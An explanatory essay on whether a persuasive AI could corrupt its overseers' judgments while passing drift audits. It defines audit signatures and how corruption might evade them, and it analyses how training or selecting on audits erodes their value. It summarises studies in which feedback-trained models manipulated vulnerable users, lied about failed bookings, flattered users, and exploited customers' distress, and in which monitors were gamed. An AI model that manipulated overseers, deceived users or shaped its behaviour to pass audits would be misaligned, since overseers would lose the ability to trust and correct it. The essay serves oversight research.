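# Can a Persuasive AI Shape Its Overseers' Judgments Without Showing Up in Audits for Corruption?

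## What is a corruption signature, and what would it mean to evade one?

Overseers are the people, panels or other AI models whose judgments developers use to approve, correct or train an AI system. An overseer might be a reviewer who decides whether an AI-drafted research plan may go ahead, or a language model that grades another model's answers during training. Overseers spend much of their time with the arguments, summaries and answers of the system they judge. We call this contact "exposure".

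Exposure to an AI changes an overseer's judgments, and often it should. A reviewer who reads a good explanation of why a certain kind of experiment fails will turn down more such experiments afterwards. This is genuine learning, a change in judgments that comes from better evidence or reasoning and would survive sound, independent reflection. Corruption is a change in judgments, caused by exposure, that the overseer would reject on such reflection. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases the overseer talks with the AI and then sincerely holds new opinions.

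Researchers already recommend monitoring this. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on the risks of many AI agents acting together, says the field still needs ways to protect human operators from manipulation, social engineering and information overload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes retrospective audits of oversight, regular practice without AI assistance, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, partly to prevent what it calls "cognitive surrender" after long exposure.

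A corruption signature is a measurable pattern in an overseer's judgments that an audit can look for because it is more likely under corruption than under genuine learning. The phrase is a working label, not an established term; different papers use the terms manipulation, value corruption or sycophancy. The worry is that a persuasive AI might corrupt its overseers and leave the same pattern in their judgments that genuine learning would have left.

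### Why an overseer's judgment can fail

Most schemes for keeping AI safe treat the human as a fixed reference point. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in online AI safety discussions, argued in two short posts in December 2018 that this is a mistake. The forum index page *Human-AI Safety* lists both posts.

Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A system can fail on inputs outside the range it learned from, which researchers call distributional shift. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make the system err. For instance, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults, since people's instincts also come from experience with a narrow set of situations.

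One of Dai's illustrations is a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving the state first helps, and whether saving still helps if they never mean to resume. People have had no practice with such questions, so their gut feelings have not been trained on them. Refusing to switch the game off is not a safe default either, because if switching it off was right, refusing wastes resources that could have done more good elsewhere. Dai concluded that sensible human judgment may cover only a small, ill-defined region of possible situations, with bad judgment all around it, which is a much stronger claim than that people have a few blind spots.

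Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the analogy weaker than it seems. He fully expected snap value judgments to go wrong in unfamiliar environments, but people can also reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and don't know, which should let them notice a trick. Dai replied that explicit reasoning also has adversarial examples, in the form of arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Intuition and reasoning do check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. This check fails when both err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or when people trust one enough to override the other. Dai thought the check was adequate against other humans much of the time, despite failures such as cults and conspiracy theories, but doubted it would hold against stronger optimisation. Shah agreed on balance that extremely persuasive but wrong arguments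 probably exist. He added that explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas today's classifiers fail on adversarial examples very close to their training data.

Paul Christiano, who was developing a way to train AI systems on amplified human judgment, agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and he considered deliberating correctly much harder than manipulating values. His own work on "security amplification", which tries to make a combination of overseers harder to exploit than its members, starts from a similar concern. But he questioned how much the analogy to security holes in machine learning adds, because the details of the problem and the available remedies looked quite different to him.

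Another participant asked what it could mean for someone's values to be mistaken if those values are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer, only the intuition that a more or less random response to an alien situation does not deserve to count as a person's real values. The definition of corruption used here avoids this problem by making the overseer's own reflection the standard. However, one critic in the discussion held that reflection is dangerous and that instinct keeps it in check. For example, someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that a class of people should be killed, but be stopped by a gut feeling that this is wrong. Dai conceded that reflection goes wrong pretty often. An auditor therefore has to specify what "sound" and "independent" in the definition mean in practice.

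Dai, Shah and Christiano all accepted that some inputs influence people in ways they should not. They disagreed about how common such inputs are and how often the person would notice, and none of them offered measurements. An auditor who relies on the overseer to raise the alarm therefore depends on Shah's safeguard without evidence of how well it works against a system with a lot of practice at winning approval.

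### What the auditor compares with what

To find out whether an AI has influenced its overseers, it is safer to examine their judgments than to ask them. Asking would be the simplest audit, but the answers would be of little use. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attempts to define and measure manipulation, explains that people may misunderstand how a system affects them, and that the question itself inclines some of them to say yes.

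To do that, the auditor needs a snapshot of the overseer from before exposure, either a record of the overseer's judgments or, if the overseer is an AI model, a frozen copy of it. The frozen copy is better because the auditor can test it on new cases at any time, whereas a record of a human's judgments covers only the cases someone thought to ask about beforehand.

With only a snapshot, though, an auditor who treated every difference as damage would find damage in nearly everyone. Carroll and colleagues make this point about using a person's initial state as the baseline for harm. Drift by itself is not corruption, because people change without any manipulation and many of the changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. Similarly, Shah (2018) writes in *Alignment Newsletter 38* that he expects and wants his stated preferences to change as he learns more.

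Some of the drift would have happened without the system. To estimate how much, the auditor uses an unexposed reference overseer, someone comparable who has had no contact with the system. Suppose a scandal over faked data makes every reviewer in a field stricter. The auditor can subtract the change in the unexposed reviewers from the change in the exposed ones. Carroll and colleagues review work on recommender systems that similarly estimates "natural shifts" in users' preferences by approximating what would happen with no recommender.

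The subtraction leaves the effect of exposure, which still mixes learning with corruption. A further comparison is meant to separate them. It uses a reflecting reference overseer, who is unexposed and thinks the same questions through from neutral materials. This resembles one of Dai's proposals, in which an AI would ultimately answer to idealised humans, people in a safe and familiar setting out of reach of manipulators, and could disregard the views of actual humans who had become corrupted. Shah objected that he would often trust people who are really in a situation over people reasoning about it from afar. Christiano replied that an idealised person who thinks some experience would improve their views can choose to have it. That works in a thought experiment, but a real reflecting overseer has only a few days and a folder of documents. Much of Shah's objection therefore still applies,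 and the choice of documents matters a great deal.

A drift audit compares an overseer's present judgments with an earlier snapshot or with those of reference overseers. It also applies to AI overseers, whose stated beliefs shift with what they read and discuss too, and the underlying difficulty is the same. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that treat a person's challenge as a sign that their first answer was wrong, and it says that distinguishing genuine error correction from sycophantic capitulation at scale is an open problem.

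### Three signatures and a worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates these patterns. An overseer approves or rejects research plans drafted by an AI system, and an auditor sets aside 300 of them. The overseer discusses 100 of these plans with the AI but does not discuss another 100 of a similar kind. The last 100 are checkable cases, whose correct verdict the auditor can establish independently, perhaps because a laboratory has already carried out the plan and the overseer does not know the result. Before exposure, the overseer approves 50% of the plans in each of the first two groups and gets 80% of the checkable cases right. Unexposed reference overseers stay near those figures throughout, so outside events do not explain the later changes in the exposed overseer's verdicts.

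| | Before exposure | Corruption pattern | Learning pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, 100 discussed cases | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Approval, 100 undiscussed cases | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| Accuracy, 100 checkable cases | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Approval by reflecting reference overseers, first two groups | 50% | about 50% | about 69% |

The discussed cases alone tell the auditor nothing, since approval climbs to 70% in both patterns. The difference lies in the other rows.

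In the corruption pattern, the overseer becomes more lenient about the plans discussed with the AI but not about related plans that weren't discussed. This is the transfer signature, and it relies on reasons being general. If the AI has taught the overseer that a certain cheap control is as good as an expensive one, that lesson applies to every plan with that control, discussed or not. If the AI has only persuaded the overseer to accept particular plans, the overseer has no general reason to judge other plans differently. An auditor can measure transfer by dividing the shift on undiscussed plans by the shift on discussed ones. This ratio is 18/20, or 0.9, in the learning pattern and 0/20 in the corruption pattern. A low ratio can be innocent, because some knowledge applies only to particular cases. Learning that one laboratory's freezer is broken should change the verdict on that laboratory's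 plans but no others. The discussed and undiscussed plans therefore have to be similar in the respects that the discussions were about, and they may not be if the AI chooses which plans to discuss.

The accuracy signature is a fall in accuracy on cases whose right answer can be checked. Better evidence and reasoning should leave an overseer right at least as often as before, while a distorted standard should produce mistakes, including some on cases the auditor can check. Here accuracy goes from 80% to 72% under corruption and to 86% under learning. These changes are small for a sample of 100 cases, and how easily chance could explain the 8-point fall depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. Suppose the overseer loses 8 correct verdicts and gains none. If each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But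 if 14 verdicts go from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the net fall is the same, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The auditor therefore needs the record of each case, not just the totals. Even a real fall could have an innocent explanation, since people often get worse for a while when they take up a better method.

To check the convergence signature, the auditor compares the exposed overseers with the reflecting reference overseers. It is suspicious if the exposed overseers reach conclusions that the reflecting ones do not, because a good argument should be available, at least in principle, to someone who studies the same question without the AI. In the learning pattern, the reflecting overseers end up approving about 69% of the plans in the first two groups, which matches the exposed overseer's average across those 200 plans. In the corruption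 pattern, they stay at about 50% while the exposed overseer averages 60%. Matching percentages alone are weak evidence, because two overseers who each approve 69 plans out of 100 could still disagree about as many as 62 of them. Convergence therefore has to hold plan by plan. A mismatch also doesn't necessarily mean corruption, since the AI may have found something true that a few people with neutral documents would miss, which is one of the reasons for building such a system.

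No signature proves corruption, but each raises the odds of it. The size of the increase depends on how much more common the signature is among corrupted overseers than among honest learners. If it appeared in 60% of corrupted overseers and 10% of honest learners, finding it would multiply the odds of corruption by six. No one has measured these frequencies for real overseers, so for now the case for the signatures is based on the reasoning above.

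### What evasion would look like

Corruption evades detection when it produces the learning pattern. The overseer's figures are 70%, 68% and 86%, and the figure for the reflecting reference overseers is about 69%, but the overseer has still acquired judgments that independent, sound reflection would reject.

To avoid the transfer signature, the influence would have to change how the overseer judges plans that were never discussed in the conversations. A change in a broad standard, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for speed, could do this whether or not the new standard is a good one. To avoid the accuracy signature, the influence would have to leave the overseer right wherever the auditor can check and confine the damage to questions that have no independent answer. These requirements conflict to some extent, because the more widely a bad standard spreads, the more likely it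 is to make the overseer wrong about something the auditor can check.

The convergence signature would be absent if the AI steered overseers only toward conclusions that independent reflection would also reach. If sound reflection would endorse a conclusion, then by the definition of corruption nothing has been corrupted, however the overseer came to hold it. But an auditor who sees agreement with the reflecting overseers knows only that a particular group, with particular materials and limited time, reached the same conclusion. Their reflection may have been unsound, or their materials may have been slanted in the same direction as the AI's arguments. One could also hold that steering someone is wrong in itself, even toward a sound conclusion, in which case the definition is incomplete.

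An AI system need not plan any of this. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases its reward in training. In their causal diagrams, this means that a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the thing it influences, which here is the overseer's opinion. A system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. A system can have an incentive and never act on it because it lacks the data, training or capacity. It can also pick up manipulative habits without any plan, for example by imitating manipulative text written by people.

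Suppose, in the running example, that the developers train the AI on the overseer's approvals. Some of its explanations happen to appeal to a sweeping principle, the overseer likes them, and training makes them more frequent. The overseer then applies the principle to plans that nobody discussed. If the principle is wrong, this is corruption without the transfer signature, and it occurs without the AI having any representation of an audit. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a related route: training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing misconceptions, even if no one intended to build a persuasive system. The essay also notes that persuasion suits current training methods because the interactions are short and feedback is plentiful.

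Planned evasion requires more of the system, which would have to represent the audit, or something like it, and choose its arguments based on how they would affect the result. A drift audit cannot distinguish planned from unplanned evasion because it measures the overseer, not the AI. Testing the system itself could provide some evidence. Carroll and colleagues review several tests for intent, including whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. An auditor could change what the audit covers, let the system know, and see whether its arguments to overseers change. A system that plans around the audit should adapt at once, while a habit left over from training should persist until the next round of training.

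The difference matters most for whether secrecy helps. Hiding the list of audit cases hampers a system that plans, because it must then predict where the auditor will look, but secrecy does nothing about a habit that training has already instilled. Developers can select for such habits without showing the system the list if they keep retraining or replacing the system until it passes.

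## Why does a signature lose value once a system is rewarded for passing it?

Suppose 10% of AI systems corrupt their overseers, and a drift audit passes 95% of the harmless systems but only 20% of the corrupting ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 855 of the 900 harmless ones pass, and so do 20 of the 100 corrupting ones. That makes 875 passing systems, 20 of them corrupting, so a pass lowers the probability of corruption from 10% to about 2.3%. A fail raises it to 64%, since 80 of the 125 systems that fail are corrupting.

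Now suppose the developers adjust every system that fails and audit it again. They retrain it a little, or change how it presents its arguments, and they carry on until corrupting systems also pass 95% of the time. Then 950 systems pass and 95 of them are corrupting. That is 10%, exactly what the auditor believed before running the audit. The auditor may be using the same cases and the same arithmetic as before, and the overall pass rate has gone up from 87.5% to 95%, which could easily look like progress. The value of the audit drains away gradually as more corrupting systems pass:

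| Share of corrupting systems that pass | Probability of corruption after a pass | Probability of corruption after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 40% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

This assumes that the adjustments change the audit result and leave the corruption in place, but some might repair the system. If they repaired 40 of the 80 corrupting systems that failed, 60 corrupting systems would remain, and if those passed as often as harmless ones, 6% of the passing systems would be corrupting. The repairs would have reduced corruption, but a pass would still provide no information, because 6% of all 1,000 systems would also be corrupting. Discarding the systems that failed would have worked better, since only 2.3% of the passing systems would then be corrupting.

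### Four ways for an audit score to fail

This is a case of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal it can't observe, so it chooses by a metric, for example accepting everything that scores above some threshold. In a drift audit, the goal is that the overseer's new judgments would survive sound reflection, and we can take the metric to be the transfer ratio, the shift on undiscussed plans divided by the shift on discussed ones.

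Regressional Goodhart is the effect of luck. If a developer audits fifty versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest ratio, the winner has probably been lucky as well as good, because scores depend partly on which plans were in the sample. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the scores, and both luck and quality follow a bell curve, the winner's real advantage over the average version is likely to be only half as large as it appears. The winner is still a better choice than a version picked at random. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to deal with, because the developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount the score.

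In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary systems, a higher ratio may well mean that overseers have understood more general lessons. But a developer who keeps looking for higher ratios will eventually find a system whose overseers apply one sweeping rule to every plan they see. Their ratio is 1 or more, and a value that high is a sign of an indiscriminate rule rather than deeper understanding. Bayes' rule helps less here because data from ordinary systems don't show where the relationship breaks down.

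Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's own intervention changes the metric without affecting the goal, which can happen even when everyone involved acts in good faith. If the developer trains overseers to apply the same standard to discussed and undiscussed plans, the ratio will rise for all overseers, including any whose standard the AI has already distorted.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. The agent may choose its behaviour knowing which metric the regulator will use, or the regulator may create the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly legendary) example of British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding them. If a system benefits from approvals and developers will deploy it only if the ratio is high, it gains from arguments whose influence spreads to undiscussed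 plans, whether or not the arguments are sound.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the classification's adversarial kind is too broad to be useful and that its regressional kind is hardly what the original law was about. The first objection has some merit, since Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversarial agent can work through any of the other three mechanisms. Still, an auditor needs to know whether the audit's errors will stay fixed or change in response to the audit, and the adversarial category marks that difference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied what happens when language models are optimised against a learned score, left out adversarial effects because the models of the time were not powerful enough to produce them. It warned that its results might no longer hold once models became powerful enough.

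### Luck, heavy tails and hard selection

How much damage hard selection does depends on the errors in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two. In a drift audit, ξ contains the luck of the sample and also every way of raising the score without improving the overseer's judgment. If G and ξ are independent, and ε is the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G, the correlation between measure and goal is 1/√(1 + ε²). A small ε gives a correlation close to 1, which sounds like a good reason to trust the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it may not be one for somebody who picks only from the very top.

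The outcome depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often ξ takes very large values. Under a normal distribution, which roughly describes human height, very large values are so rare that they have little effect. Under a power law, which is closer to how wealth is distributed, they are uncommon but large enough to dominate. When G and ξ are both normal, selecting harder keeps improving the goal on average, although the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers falls extremely slowly towards zero. When G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ has an exponential distribution, the goal improves up to a point and then stays level however high the measure goes. If ξ instead follows a power law, the goal improves at first, then gets worse until the selected options are no better than options chosen at random, because nearly every extreme score then comes from an extreme discrepancy. If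 G also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and the measure remains excellent if G has the heavier one.

For heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction ε of the candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, a developer would have to keep at least the top 49%, which is barely selective. With a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is the top 14%. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and no one is likely to validate a drift audit to that standard.

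The transfer ratio has a heavy tail because its denominator can be close to zero. If approval of the discussed plans rises by 1 point and approval of the undiscussed plans happens to rise by 5, the ratio is 5. A developer who picked the system with the highest ratio out of 1,000 would usually get one that had hardly changed the overseer's view of the discussed plans. The auditor can fix this by disregarding ratios with small denominators or capping the score. A capped score can't have a heavy tail, but many systems may then sit at the cap, and the auditor can't tell from the score which of them got there by teaching the overseer something true.

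El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case closer to an overseer's, in which an algorithm changes the person whose answers it relies on. A recommender offers content, represented by a number, and the user says whether the number should be higher or lower. The user has a fixed underlying preference, but the stated preference drifts towards whatever the user has already consumed. The measure's only error is to underestimate this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, but the setting that ranked first on the measure scored 986 on the goal. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the result suggestive, not compelling. But someone who knows roughly what overseers value could easily make the same mistake and underestimate how much exposure will change them.

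Most of these results assume that ξ is independent of G. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and G varies more than ξ, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67m when the two are independent, 0.60m when c is 0.5, and 0.78m when c is −0.3. Dependence changes the share of the score that reflects the goal, but the goal still rises with the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure vanishes.

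For heavy-tailed discrepancies, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. As the threshold m rises, the average goal among the selected options falls toward its minimum, roughly as (η/m)^(β−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and a larger β means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the goal by 4 if β is 3 and by 16 if β is 5. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse in this example, although it helps under independence, because a large discrepancy of a given size comes with a smaller goal when the tail is lighter.

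This is one constructed example, and nobody has measured the joint distribution for a real drift audit. Dependence between G and ξ seems likely there, though, because a talent for persuading people without good reasons would lower G and could also raise ξ. An auditor who knows how the errors are distributed but not which systems they favour can't tell which of these results applies. The theorems also describe the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, while a real developer chooses among a few dozen or a few thousand versions.

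### Where the pressure comes from

Developers can train a system on audit results or use the results only to choose which system to deploy. A system might also anticipate the audit on its own. All three can raise the pass rate of corrupting systems, but they work at different speeds and leave different traces.

Training on audit results is the most direct way a signature loses value. After each audit, developers update the system towards whatever it did when it scored well, possibly thousands of times. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes training with a "behavioral selection model", in which patterns in a system's processing gain influence according to their consequences. Unplanned habits of argument that happen to produce good audit results would spread in this way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) and *A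 Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) both report that when developers penalised models during training based on a monitor's verdict, the monitor's readings tended to improve more than the behaviour.

Choosing systems by their test results can weaken a signature much less than rewarding them for passing. If developers replace each failing system with a fresh one of the same general kind, the figure of 2.3% still holds, however many they replace. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this argument with other numbers. In its example, only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned AI, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned and 90% of misaligned systems. Developers who run the test only after training, and start again with another method after each failure, end up with an aligned system half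 of the time. If they train against the test instead, the chance is probably still about 10%.

The post compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence is a decent test, but it fails if a poster announces the offer and the sentence beforehand, because anyone can then look up the translation.

The post admits that real selection is a step towards training on the scores, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but it says that this causes far less trouble in practice. A commenter pointed out that the methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps little. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects a sharp division between training and validation signals because almost everything in a training objective correlates somewhat with alignment.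 It adds that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. This is one reason to keep audit results out of training.

Repeating an audit may also help less than expected. If the errors in a second audit were independent of those in the first, only 4 of the 100 corrupting systems would pass both, along with about 812 harmless ones, so the probability that a system passing both was corrupting would fall to 0.5%. But if the 20 corrupting systems that passed the first audit did so because of some stable feature, they would pass the second too. When developers build the next generation from systems that passed, the new systems inherit that feature.

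Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies this effect over many generations in a toy simulation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a separate true value. Models with higher test scores contribute more to the next generation. Deceptive beliefs score as well as beneficial ones but have negative true value, and a group of neutral beliefs scores lower. When deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the initial pool, they rose to about 32% on average, because selection on the test mostly removed the neutral beliefs but couldn't separate deceptive beliefs from beneficial ones. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined better evaluators, tests that changed over time and random variation in the models. The simulation shows that selection alone can make deceptive beliefs more common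 without anyone training on the test, but it assumes that these beliefs score as well as beneficial ones, so it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

A system that anticipates the audit can adapt to it at once, without repeated training or selection. The auditor's 20% figure came from corrupting systems that did not plan around the audit, so it does not apply to one that does. Developers who train on audit results or select systems by them can count how often they have done so and give a pass less weight accordingly, but they have no such record of anticipation.

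Good results from past systems are also weak evidence about motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Redwood post, notes that systems that behave almost identically in training may behave very differently in deployment, depending on why they behaved that way in training. How well current models can recognise that they are being evaluated is a separate, empirical question.

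### What happened when approval was the reward

No published experiment has rewarded a system for passing a drift audit of its overseers. The closest one rewarded a system for user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its maker had already trained to be safe. They had it talk with users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model towards the answers that users liked and away from the others, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until user satisfaction stopped rising.

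In the 128,000 opening situations, users discussed harmful temptations as if with a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something risky, or raised political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

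At first all of the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The background information described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to manipulate the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. In a follow-up check, it could do this even without a description of the users as gullible.

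Averaging across overseers would hide this from a drift audit. If one overseer in 50 is susceptible and that person's approval rate rises by 20 points, the average over all 50 rises by 0.4 points, too little for an audit of ordinary size to detect. Standard tests of the model also often missed the effects of training. Even when every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model's scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often didn't change. With 2% susceptible users, they were no different from the original model's.

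Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In this case, the filter worked much like an audit whose verdicts enter training.

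This is limited evidence about overseers, because the users were simulated and most conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Williams and colleagues also think that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and so can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. They make an exception for annotators who talk with the model themselves, since the conversation reveals information about them. That exception applies to overseers with long exposure to a model.

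A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down, so the user ratings may be only part of the cause.

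More recent work has found this kind of targeting in models given no special training for it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, first recorded which of two options a model recommended to a customer, then told the model to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer said that money was extremely tight, and the model recommended a $150 voucher over a $420 refund because money was tight. Of 15 models, 14 followed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial strain to promote it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with one saying the opposite, such as that money was no problem. In the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points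 more than the matching message did.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect the exploitation from the conversation alone. Classifiers trained to do this were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while language models without such training averaged 62% at best. The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. When the model was instructed to hide its goal, the classifiers could barely detect whether a goal lay behind a recommendation until the researchers trained them on several styles of instruction.

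## Can influence pass for learning by spreading to cases nobody discussed?

The transfer signature is based on the assumption that an overseer who has learned a general lesson will apply it to undiscussed plans, while one who has merely given way on particular plans will not. But an overseer will apply a false lesson to new plans just as readily as a true one. Suppose the AI convinces the overseer that a cheap control catches contamination as well as an expensive one, when the cheap one actually misses half of it. The overseer will then approve all plans that use the cheap control, including ones the AI never brought up.

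A framing can have the same effect, for instance if the overseer comes to see every rejected plan as a delay for patients. A new standard of evidence can too, if the overseer starts accepting one pilot run instead of requiring at least three. The order in which people consider cases can also affect which principles they endorse afterwards. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) reports a survey experiment in which reminding people of ideological norms first made their answers on policies follow ideology more closely, although the reminder didn't argue for any particular policy.

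The running example now needs a third column, for influence that has spread:

| Change in percentage points | Local persuasion | Genuine learning | Influence that has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of discussed plans | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Approval of undiscussed plans | 0 | +18 | +18 |
| Discussed shift minus undiscussed shift | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Gap to the unexposed reference overseer, undiscussed plans | 0 | 18 | 18 |

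Only local persuasion produces the transfer signature, which is the 20 in the third row. In the last row, the unexposed reference overseer still approves 50% of the undiscussed plans, while the exposed overseer approves 68%. This 18-point gap is good evidence that exposure changed the overseer's judgment, but it isn't evidence of corruption, because an honest lesson produces the same gap as a misleading one.

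Political scientists face the same limit. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ask whether changing one political opinion changes related ones, which they call dynamic constraint. In their model, a piece of information bears directly on issue A but not on issue B, and an unobservable general belief system may link a person's attitudes to the two. Their assumptions allow 32 causal arrangements. If the information changes the attitude to A but not to B, only three arrangements remain, and in none of them does the change pass through the belief system. If both attitudes change, Coppock and Green can draw no firm conclusion about the route. An auditor would also need to know whether the general belief was right, which even proof that the influence went through it would not show.

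### How far persuasion spreads among people

Persuading people on one topic often changes their views on other topics very little. Coppock and Green randomly assigned people to read either no article or one of four newspaper opinion pieces, which argued for libertarian positions on transport, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the financial industry. They then asked everyone four questions on each topic. All four pieces criticised wasteful or meddling government, so a reader who accepted that criticism had a reason to shift on the other topics too. The participants were two samples of the general public and 2,181 "elites", such as congressional staff, journalists and people in finance.

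The pieces changed attitudes on their own topic in 39 of 48 tests. They changed attitudes on other topics in 9 of 144 tests, and none of those nine results remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Coppock and Green put the average effect on other topics at 1.4% of the direct effect, which a later *Errata* note corrects to −1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. In the terms of a drift audit, the transfer ratio was about zero. The experiment detected no greater transfer among elites, although their estimate was less precise. Follow-up interviews after 10 days and after a month found no delayed adjustment.

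Some of those readers presumably learned something true about railways or tax codes, yet they still didn't apply it elsewhere. If honest learners often show this local pattern, the transfer signature is weak evidence of corruption. In the earlier example, finding a signature that appeared in 60% of corrupted overseers and 10% of honest learners multiplied the odds of corruption by six. If it appeared in 50% of honest learners, finding it would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

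How far influence spreads depends a lot on how similar the cases are. Within a topic, the effects on the four questions were fairly consistent. Coppock and Green expect more spread between more closely related attitudes, up to the point where two questions measure the same attitude twice. An auditor will therefore find transfer after almost any persuasion if they choose undiscussed plans that are nearly copies of the discussed ones, and after almost none if they choose plans that are only distantly related.

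Past agreement between two verdicts is a poor guide to whether a change in one will spread to the other. In another experiment, Coppock and Green asked whether employers should be allowed to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Adding the words "who have deeply held religious convictions" raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Answers on marriage licences, same-sex marriage and school prayer did not shift with it, although they correlated with the answer on hiring and with each other at between 0.3 and 0.7. An auditor might similarly pair two kinds of research plan because the overseer has always approved or rejected them together, then find that a sound lesson about one doesn't change the overseer's verdicts on the other. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, a researcher's blog post, also describes the evidence that changing one belief changes related ones as weak,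 in both the public and elites. It gives "cognitive intractability" as a promising explanation, meaning that it is too hard to work out what a changed belief implies for all the others.

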